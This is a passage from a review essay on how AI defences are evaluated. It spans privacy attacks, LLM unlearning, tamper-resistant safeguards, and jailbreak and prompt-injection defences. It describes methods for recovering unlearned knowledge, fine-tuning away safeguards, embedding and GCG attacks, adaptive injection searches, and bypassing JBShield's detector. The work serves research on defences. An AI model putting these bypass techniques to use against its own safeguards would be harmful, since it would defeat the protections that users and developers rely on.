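| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Training on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

Training on synthetic images appeared to cut leakage by 90%, from 13.4% to 1.3%, but the cut for the canaries is 28%. In this row and the rows for RelaxLoss and SELENA, both columns come from the same attack, LiRA, so they differ only because of which records the team measured. RelaxLoss and DP-SGD leak equally on the average record, but RelaxLoss leaks nearly eight times as much on the canaries.

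HAMP and MoCo did need new attacks. HAMP scrambles the model's confidence values and preserves only the order of the labels. This removes information that LiRA needs, much as gradient masking removes information that PGD needs. Another attack uses only whether the model correctly labels 18 shifted or mirrored copies of a record, and it identified almost three times as many ordinary records as LiRA did.

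### A baseline nobody had tuned

DP-SGD, in the last row, is the standard method of private training. It limits how much any one record can affect each training step and adds random noise, which gives a mathematical bound on what an attacker can learn. Smaller values of the bound's parameter, $\varepsilon$, mean stronger privacy. Researchers who proposed other defences usually compared them with DP-SGD at an $\varepsilon$ of about 4 to 8, which requires enough noise to reduce accuracy. None of the earlier evaluations that Aerni's team re-examined included a DP-SGD network with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which made it easy for the new defences to look more useful.

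These defences have no proof of privacy, however, so DP-SGD does not need one to be compared with them. Aerni's team reduced the noise until accuracy reached 91%. This pushed $\varepsilon$ above $10^8$, which makes the guarantee worthless, but the network still leaked far less in practice than under any of the five rival defences. A second version, with 88.3% accuracy, leaked 2.7% on the canaries, a tenth of HAMP's figure at about the same accuracy.

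When the team pushed DP-SGD to 91.8% accuracy, it lost its advantage over SELENA. Its leakage jumped to 63.2%, more than SELENA's leakage at 92.9% accuracy. All these results come from one dataset. But the original comparisons would have been misleading even with a perfect attack, because they compared a defence tuned for accuracy with one tuned for a provable privacy guarantee.

### Model inversion: the attack and the judge

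Model inversion tries to reconstruct what a training class looks like, such as the face of a person whom a face-recognition network can identify. The usual attack, PPA, adjusts the input to an image generator until the network recognises the output as the target. A separate network, Inception-v3, then classifies the reconstructions, and leakage is the share it assigns to the right person.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, point out that testers generally ran PPA with its published settings, even on defences that alter the gradients it follows. They raised its learning rate tenfold and replaced its loss with cross-entropy or a variant whose gradient doesn't vanish when the network becomes confident. They also ran the new versions on the undefended network, so the two gains can be calculated. These are results for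 FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, taking the best attack for each network:

| Network | Leakage, published settings | Leakage, best attack | Reduction from undefended, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | – |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 71.8 → 27.7 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 42.2 → 9.6 |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 67.2 → 51.0 |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 34.9 → 33.8 |
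| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 6.9 → 9.3 |

NegLS and Trap-MID lose most of their apparent benefit. RoLSS leaks a third more than its tests had suggested, but so does much else, and its advantage over the undefended network hardly changes. On CelebA, the other dataset, the gain from NegLS even grows, from 11.9 to 33.6 points, because the new attacks helped much more against the undefended network than against NegLS. (NegLS may also still be resisting the new attacks for reasons that a better one would remove.)

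Smith and his co-authors then re-evaluated the same reconstructed images with a different judge, an Inception network with adversarial training, which relies more on features that people can see. One of the networks under attack also had adversarial training, which practitioners use for purposes other than privacy.

| Judge of the same FaceScrub images | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Apparent effect on leakage |
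|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Inception | 82.3% | 43.0% | −39.3 points |
| Adversarially trained Inception | 46.3% | 90.1% | +43.8 points |

Adversarial training roughly halves leakage when measured with one judge and nearly doubles it when measured with the other. Smith's team treat neither judge as correct. The figures fit their conclusion that the standard judge understates leakage from networks that rely on visible features. For several dedicated defences, though, the second judge recognised fewer faces than the standard one, so it does not always measure more leakage. Asking people whether they recognise the faces would be a more direct test.

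A comparison of leakage alone also misses any loss of robustness. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026), the same researchers found that three defences, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, reduced leakage in proportion to how much they increased the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. To test whether this vulnerability caused the reduction, they reversed adversarial training and deliberately taught networks to rely on features that people cannot see. Leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%. In the later study, a network of this kind leaked 5.8% on FaceScrub, and the new attacks did not raise the figure. The gain in privacy held up, but such a network is less robust to adversarial examples.

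### Unlearning

Unlearning means altering a trained language model to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The standard measure is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a model whose score drops to about that level appears to have lost the knowledge.

Unlearning's inventors had presented it as safer than refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous questions but which attackers can often bypass. To test that claim, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with a refusal-trained version of the same model, Zephyr-7B, as well as with the original.

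| Model | Biology score, no attack | Highest score after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% |

RMU adds noise to the model's internal values when a hazardous topic comes up. The most successful attack on it compared those values in the original and altered models, found one direction in each layer that accounted for the difference, and removed that direction. The attack didn't change the parameters, so the knowledge must still have been there. It eliminated RMU's apparent gain of 34.5 points and left RMU worse than refusal training.

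Earlier testers had reported that GCG, a gradient-based search for text that overrides a model's safeguards, did not work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues attribute this to the noise disrupting the search. GCG raised the score to 53.9% with a modified loss and the text placed before the question instead of after it. The model still often gave wrong or overconfident answers in conversation, so a recovered multiple-choice score overstates how much practical help an attacker gets.

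NPO held up best in the table but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by six points. However, a short round of further training (fine-tuning) on 1,000 harmless biology texts restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models. RMU's threat model covers only attackers who cannot see or change the parameters, so it excludes this fine-tuning. The result still matters for any model that people can download.

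### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

Fine-tuning on the forgotten material itself is harder to interpret. If the score rises, the model may have recovered its old knowledge or simply learned it from the attacker's examples. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separate the two as follows:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the exact years of unrelated events.
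2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Knowing when one treaty was signed does not help with the date of an earthquake, so any rise on the last fifth must come from knowledge that was still in the parameters. Fine-tuning also makes a model better at answering the questions in general. Deeb and Roger therefore fine-tune the original model in the same way and report

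$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning}}$$

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method they tried. This rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived unlearning, because a model that knew nothing would still guess a quarter of four-option questions correctly. Most of the knowledge survived even after correcting for guessing. If the original model scores 65%, a rate of 88% means a score of 57%, which keeps about four fifths of the original's margin over guessing.

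Deeb and Roger's fourth set of facts paired invented names with random birth dates, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. In a post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that a reviewer found names listed with several different birthdays. After he and Deeb corrected this, the attack no longer recovered anything, and unlearning seemed to have removed the facts, unlike in the other datasets. Several popular tests of unlearning use invented facts of this kind. Under the same attack, an unlearning method can therefore do well on such a test and poorly on knowledge from ordinary training, though so far the evidence is one dataset.

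Later results are mostly similar. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, pruning and removing a direction often restored nearly the original accuracy in models unlearned with newer methods related to RMU. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found recoverable knowledge after some methods, but its direction-removal test confirmed none after two others, GradDiff and NPO-ILU. The weak test remains common. In August 2026, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* described standard unlearning scores as based on ordinary questions, without any attempt to extract knowledge.

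### Safeguards that should survive fine-tuning

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune the safeguards away. Two defences from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, aimed to prevent this. The RepNoise paper reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The TAR paper described tests with 28 real attacks and reported that the model withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

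Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the RepNoise test with the released model and the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. They ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one after the same fine-tuning. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result, so it was accurate for one particular order of the examples. However, an attacker can try several orders and keep the most successful run.

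TAR also failed when the team changed only the random seed. Other small changes, such as a different implementation of the same fine-tuning, a new learning-rate schedule or a slightly different prompt format, could also change whether a safeguard appeared to work. All these attacks stayed within the threat models that the safeguards' inventors had set out, which covered only fine-tuning.

At the request of TAR's inventors, Qi's team ran their main tests on a newer version of the model. In the published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Tamirisa and colleagues claim that TAR greatly improves resistance to tampering and withstands "hundreds of steps", far fewer than 5,000.

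Another approach, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes, is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this the biggest advance so far. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, because the model has little of it to recover. Roger cautions that a filter may miss enough for a large model to work out the rest, and that developers would have to get the filtering right on the first expensive training run.

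Counting fine-tuning steps may also be the wrong measure, because a safeguard could withstand any number of them and still fail against a well-chosen prompt. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that someone running a downloaded model often doesn't need to retrain it, since changing the prompt or the model's internal values takes far fewer resources. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

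## 2023 to 2026: Language-model defences tested on fixed lists of prompts

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it comply anyway. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, message or file that an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) reads while doing a legitimate task for the user. Refusal is usually the right response to a jailbreak attempt, but an agent that stops work whenever it reads an injection fails the user. Testers of injection defences therefore also measure how often the agent completes the user's task.

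Many developers tested their defences only on published lists of jailbreaks or injections that had worked on earlier models. Others ran an automatic attack from an older paper without adapting it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call this testing "strictly worse" than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. The criticism is fair for the fixed lists, because even the inventors of defensive distillation had computed new attack inputs on the network they were defending.

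### Why text is harder to test than images

An image attack can follow the gradient of the loss by changing pixel values slightly, but a prompt is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. GCG, the gradient-guided search that earlier testers had tried on unlearned models, can therefore use gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, which it then has to test. According to Nasr's team, GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise 20 tokens.

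Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that automatic attacks on text often fail even against undefended models, and that human attackers still outperform them. The measured gain from a defence may therefore not be an upper bound on the true gain. For text, the failure of an attack with no distance limit is also no longer a warning sign, because attacks on text never have such a limit and often fail anyway.

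Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that without an agreed perturbation budget it is unclear what counts as an attack. If a prompt already contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the attacker has gained nothing. To decide whether an attack succeeded, a grader also has to judge whether the answer is harmful, whereas an image label is simply right or wrong. And companies update their hosted models without notice, so the "before" and "after" tests may involve different models even if the tester changed only the defence.

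Rando and his co-authors also record the more hopeful view that a good defence might be easier to build against jailbreaks than for image classifiers. A jailbreak defence only has to prevent certain behaviour in every context, while an image classifier must still be able to give every label in the right context. This difference does not make a defence easier to test.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

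Nasr's team attacked twelve defences from four families. Prompting defences add text to the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to block harmful requests. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that filter the model's inputs or outputs.

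The last family of defences depends on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless summarising task the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection.

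Every attack in the study repeats the same loop. It proposes candidate prompts, scores how well they work on the defended system, selects the promising ones and uses them to update the next proposals. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- GCG used gradients to choose tokens. The team tried it only on RPO and generally found such attacks unreliable.
- A language model wrote prompts, saw the response and a score, and tried again for five rounds. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model's parameters towards what had scored well, over 32 sessions per test case.
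- An evolutionary search kept a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrote them, another rated the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after at most 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives attack success rates. For the filters and MELON, both figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model.

| Defence | Family | Fixed or weaker attacks, where stated | Adaptive attack |
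|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case |
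| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task required, so reminding the model of the user's task did not help. Others imitated the system's standing instructions. Against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached 76% success without a description of the defence. When the team supplied one, the search soon found injections that took effect only in the first of the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

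Earlier attacks had produced similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts that Zhan and co-authors bypassed eight prompt-injection defences earlier in 2025, each more than half the time. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner beat ten detectors of adversarial images by attacking the classifier and detector together.

The figures are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr's team chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and mostly kept the benchmark its inventors had used. For example, RPO's 98% is for harmful requests to a chatbot, while PIGuard's 71% is for injections into an agent's data.

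### The same attack with the defence removed

A high success rate on the defended model limits the possible benefit of a defence even if nobody has attacked the undefended one. If an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of the test cases, the defended model's true robust accuracy is at most $1-s$. The undefended model's robust accuracy cannot be below zero, so

$$R(g)-R(f)\;\le\;R(g)\;\le\;1-s$$

On the cases tested, RPO can therefore have added at most 2 percentage points, and StruQ and Circuit Breakers cannot have added anything. The limit for PIGuard is 29 points, which is too high to show whether it helps.

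Nasr's team tested some of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks, and for these it also ran the search with the defence removed. The table shows some results from 80 attack scenarios. Its second column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed | Fixed prompts succeed | Search succeeds |
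|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| with Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| with PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| with MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| with Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| with PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 35% | 100% |
| with MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% |

MetaSecAlign appears to cut successful attacks by 30 points with fixed prompts, but cuts them by only 4 points with the search. PIGuard's gain on Gemini barely shrinks, from 30 points to 29, and its gain with the search is 26 to 39 points across all four models in the study. But with PIGuard, the agent on Gemini also completes only about half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the benefit would remain if someone tuned the filter to raise fewer false alarms.

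The fixed prompts never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, even without a defence, so testing with them could not have shown any improvement. The "as low as 1%" figure for prompting defences matches a test of Spotlighting on a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. That model's attack success rate was only 5% without Spotlighting.

The team conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over the undefended model. This fits the results for Gemini and Llama but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate by 28 points. Since the search failed to break a quarter of the scenarios on the undefended GPT-5 Mini, the true gain could be larger or smaller than 28 points. The team expect more search to break that model too, and report that results vary a lot from run to run.

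The human attackers' results provide some evidence of how much the search missed. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, which covered every defence tested on AgentDojo, the search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively in 100%. Some of PIGuard's apparent benefit may therefore come from the search's weakness. The humans had an advantage, since up to several hundred people worked on a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored lower than the search.

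The competition offered the same task with and without a defence, but the results are hard to use as a baseline comparison. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 32.5% with the Protect AI filter. The filter is unlikely to have made injections easier. The rate is a share of submissions, so it depends on who entered each challenge and what they had learned from earlier ones.

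### Circuit Breakers

Andy Zou and co-authors introduced Circuit Breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The method trains a model to divert the internal values that lead to harmful text, so that a harmful answer breaks down into nonsense. Zou's team tested it more widely than most. One of their attacks optimised the input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens. An attacker can change these numbers by any amount, and so can follow gradients as in an attack on an image. The resulting numbers need not correspond to real words.

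The attack had no distance limit, yet it succeeded in only 9.6% of cases on one defended model and 15.7% on the other, which is the same warning sign seen in earlier work. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, took the low figures as a hint that the attack was failing, and made three changes to it. They used only the sign of the gradient at each step, because the original optimiser was very sensitive to its step size. They started from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of x's, which the model had tended to repeat in its answers. They also collected 20 responses during each attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

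| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B with Circuit Breakers | Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same with 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

They did no tuning. The attack also succeeded every time on three undefended models, though neither defended version came from any of them. This mismatch does not affect the conclusion, because with a 100% attack success rate the defended versions cannot have improved on any baseline.

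Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong against hosted models, whose users can only send text. These attacks matter for models anyone can download. Nasr's team later reached a 100% attack success rate against the defence from Zou's team using text alone. Zou's team had released its models and code, and Schwinn and Geisler thank the team for helping with the re-evaluation.

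### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

JBShield computes two scores from a model's internal values, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its inventors reported that adapted GCG attacks never succeeded against it on Llama 3 8B, but they did not describe the attack's loss in detail. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own version of the attack in three stages and tested each on 100 harmful requests. Their success rates count only the requests for which the search produced a candidate attack, so the last column converts them to a common base.

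| What the attack optimises | Candidates found | Success per candidate | Success per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Lower harmful-content score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

The successful attacks lowered the harmful-content score below its threshold without hiding the signs of a jailbreak. This was enough because the detector flags a request only when it finds both. Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as the strongest, but per request it does no better than lowering the harmful-content score alone. JBShield also has a second component that adjusts the model's internal values. Even with this component, the combined attack succeeded on 27 requests.

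The original 0% was therefore too low by at least 47 points. It is less clear how much protection JBShield adds, because Derya and Sunar do not report how often the same attacks work on undefended Llama 3.

They also designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's internal values align with a "refusal direction", a pattern associated with refusing, at three layers for each of the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint. RTV flags a prompt if its fingerprint is far from those of both harmless prompts and openly harmful ones, which the model should refuse by itself. RTV caught all 164 prompts made to beat JBShield, but these were static attacks, not designed to evade RTV.

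Derya and Sunar then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of it, which few inventors do. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The simpler of their two attacks minimises

$$-\cos(r_{18},h_{18})+\frac{\lambda}{d_+^2+\epsilon}$$

where the first term weakens refusal at layer 18, $d_+$ is the fingerprint's distance from those of harmless prompts, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The text describes the second term as pulling the fingerprint towards the harmless prompts. But the fraction gets smaller as $d_+$ grows, so minimising the formula as printed would push the fingerprint away from them and make detection more likely. The stronger attack has the same term. Of the five weights the pair tried, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term was getting in the way.

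This may be only a misprint, but if the code matches the formula, the 7% is weak evidence about RTV. The runs also averaged 514 of a permitted 600 steps, so many must have stopped at the limit, and nobody has reported a longer search. An attacker may not need one, because RTV missed 42% of prompts made with PAIR, an older method in which one language model repeatedly rephrases a request to another. Not every missed prompt would have produced a harmful answer, but the 7% does not reflect this weakness.

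### When the grader is wrong

A program can check whether an agent sent the attacker's email. Deciding whether an answer to a jailbreak is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave it to another language model. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share $p$ of requests, and the grader flags a share $r$ of harmful answers and a share $q$ of harmless ones. The reported success rate is

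$$\hat p = r\,p+q\,(1-p)$$

If $r$ and $q$ are the same before and after the defence, the reported gain is the true gain multiplied by $r-q$. A poor grader then makes every defence look less useful than it is, and if the grader guesses at random, $r=q$ and the reported gain is zero.

The larger danger is that the defence changes how the model writes, which changes $r$ and $q$. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time both before and after the defence, and the grader flags 10% of harmless answers throughout. The grader recognises 90% of the undefended model's harmful answers but only 30% of the defended model's, because they are oddly worded. The reported rate then falls from 50% to 20%, although the attack succeeds just as often. Grading errors can also hide a real improvement. If a defence cuts true success from 50% to 10% but makes the grader flag 40% of harmless answers, while it still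 recognises 90% of harmful ones, the reported rate falls only from 50% to 45%.

Graders do vary in this way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with human labels on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The accuracy of the grader from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests to 58% on those from a larger Google model. Guessing would score 50%. The test was hard because another automatic grader had already judged every answer harmful. The paper suggests that the nonsensical output of Circuit Breakers might cause more grading errors, but does not test this.

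*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested automated graders on 596 answers that people had labelled. The dedicated HarmBench classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so it counted about 17% more successful attacks than people did. Three general chat models used as graders found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Grading the same answers with the least sensitive of them would give less than a tenth of the true success rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used a different sample, which included harmless exchanges chosen to resemble harmful ones, and found that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 26.8% of harmless cases. At that rate, a perfect defence would appear to fail on more than a quarter of requests.

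Attacks that make many attempts multiply such errors. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 20 harmless answers 64% of the time. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Schwinn and Geisler used 20 responses per request, which carries the same risk, so they checked a sample by hand. They found one false alarm, on a request where other responses were harmful.

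Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a defence uses the grader itself to block harmful answers. The defence then gets a perfect score by definition, even if the grader misjudges some answers. Nasr's team checked all their successful attacks by hand, partly because their reinforcement-learning attacker had learned to raise its score against StruQ just by repetition.

### What inventors claim now

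The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) claims better overall security than the earlier SecAlign against fixed prompts and GCG. It describes itself as an initial step "rather than solving PI" (prompt injection). GCG is a weaker test here than the search that reached 96%.

The paper's best-supported result is that varying the position of injections in the training examples made an agent more useful. SecAlign always put the injection at the end, which taught models to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's. An agent trained on these examples completed 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks. None of the fixed attacks succeeded against it, partly because it often returned nothing. Placing about half of the injections at the beginning raised completion to 84.5%, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded.

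Fixed lists are still used, though some inventors of defences now state which claims such tests can support. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which rewrites prompts before they reach the model, tests only against attackers who are unaware of the defence and claims no robustness against those who know its rule.

Others have begun to report results under adaptive attacks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, first re-tested seven of Nasr's twelve defences on a small model. The defences' worst results averaged 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. Part of that difference may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable.

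Their own defence, RETA, trains an agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's task. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages on two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. With 40 cases per attack, those averages are 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. If each success fell on a different case, an attacker who could try all six attacks would succeed on 17.5% of cases against one model and 22.5% against the other. That is still a good result, but it comes from the inventors' own tests.

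*CoER* (2026), which trains attacker and defender against each other, reports success rates of 0.18% to 0.47% for six attackers. The attackers appear to be frozen versions from the same training programme, so the test is closer to a transfer attack than to an adaptive one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) is better designed for a before-and-after comparison because it trains a new attacker for each target, whether undefended or defended.

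*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that evolved its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such code works best when the defender knows exactly what to block, which is rarely the case with harmful advice.

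*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests classifiers that screen a model's conversations for harmful content. The system refuses only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, people found no universal jailbreak, defined as a single jailbreak that draws answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. A jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would not count, so the result does not show that the system blocks every harmful answer. The result also depends on how hard the attackers tried, and researchers disagree about whether a defence should have to withstand an unlimited search.

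Current models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used attacks written by AI agents, and the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted only 66% of them at the full query budget. Some developers have therefore moved the defence outside the model. For example, CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Nasr's team left such systems out because injections would fail by design in most of the team's scenarios and the approach suits only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how to attack these systems properly, but as of June 2026 it still described their resistance to a strong, optimised attack as unknown.

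## Does a defence that only makes attacks costlier count as an improvement?

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, but one may still exist. Researchers disagree about whether a system is any more robust if a skilled team would need a year to find such a jailbreak rather than a minute.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues took the strict view that if two defences are equally robust and an attack takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other, robustness has not increased. They also saw no point in limiting attackers artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps. Nasr and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. In their study of twelve defences, they assessed whether each one works, not how hard it is to break. They make an exception for systems that, as in cryptography,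 would take more computation to break than current technology can supply, but not for a defence that a cluster of GPUs (the chips that run most neural networks) can break within 24 hours.

There are good reasons for this view. Robust accuracy depends on which damaging inputs exist, not on how long it takes to find one. Attacks also become faster whenever somebody has a better idea. For example, an attack designed for dummy classes outdid a complete run of AutoAttack in three steps. A defence whose only merit was slowing AutoAttack down tenfold would have lost that merit when the new attack appeared.

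Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that evaluations should measure how much effort an attack takes. Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break in. For example, one model might comply immediately with a request for a defamatory article about a public figure, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%. Real attackers have limited resources and choose the targets that offer the best return, so on this view a defender only has to make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

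Athalye's group want to measure the true robust accuracy, $R(g)$, which puts no limit on the attacker's search, while Ehghaghi's group want to measure accuracy against an attacker who stops at a realistic search budget. Slowing an attack down can raise accuracy under that budget without changing $R(g)$.

The argument for cost is at its best when failed attempts are dangerous for the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure gets the attacker banned with probability $b$. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

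$$P=\frac{p}{p+b(1-p)}$$

With $b=5\%$, a defence that cuts $p$ from 10% to 1% cuts $P$ from 69% to 17%, however patient the attacker is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes monitoring that could serve this purpose. Automated systems look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and the stated aim for cybersecurity is to make malicious use harder at scale.

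But an attacker with 20 accounts is back to a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker can also search for attacks on a different model, where the provider can't see the attempts. Ehghaghi's team ran GCG on a model with half a billion parameters and tried the results on a different model with eight billion, where about 15% of the harmful requests succeeded. Providers also can't ban someone who has downloaded the model. And a universal jailbreak takes a lot of work to develop, but other people can then reuse it with almost no effort until the provider fixes the vulnerability.

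Making attacks take more effort is a real benefit for a hosted service whose provider watches for attacks and repairs weaknesses quickly, but it is worth much less for a model that anyone can download. In both cases, evaluations should report how much effort an attack takes, because the success rate at a single search budget can make the same defence look excellent or useless, depending on the budget chosen.

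### From one attempt to 500

In the earlier example of a drop from 10% to 1%, but without bans, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$ if attempts are independent, the same formula as for repeated random starts.

| Attempts | Attack succeeds, before the defence | Attack succeeds, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 25 | 93% | 22% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
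| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99% |

The measured gain is 9 points with one attempt, peaks at 71 points with 25, and is below one point with 500. All three are correct measurements of the same two models. A tester who can choose the number of attempts after seeing the results can therefore choose how large a gain to report.

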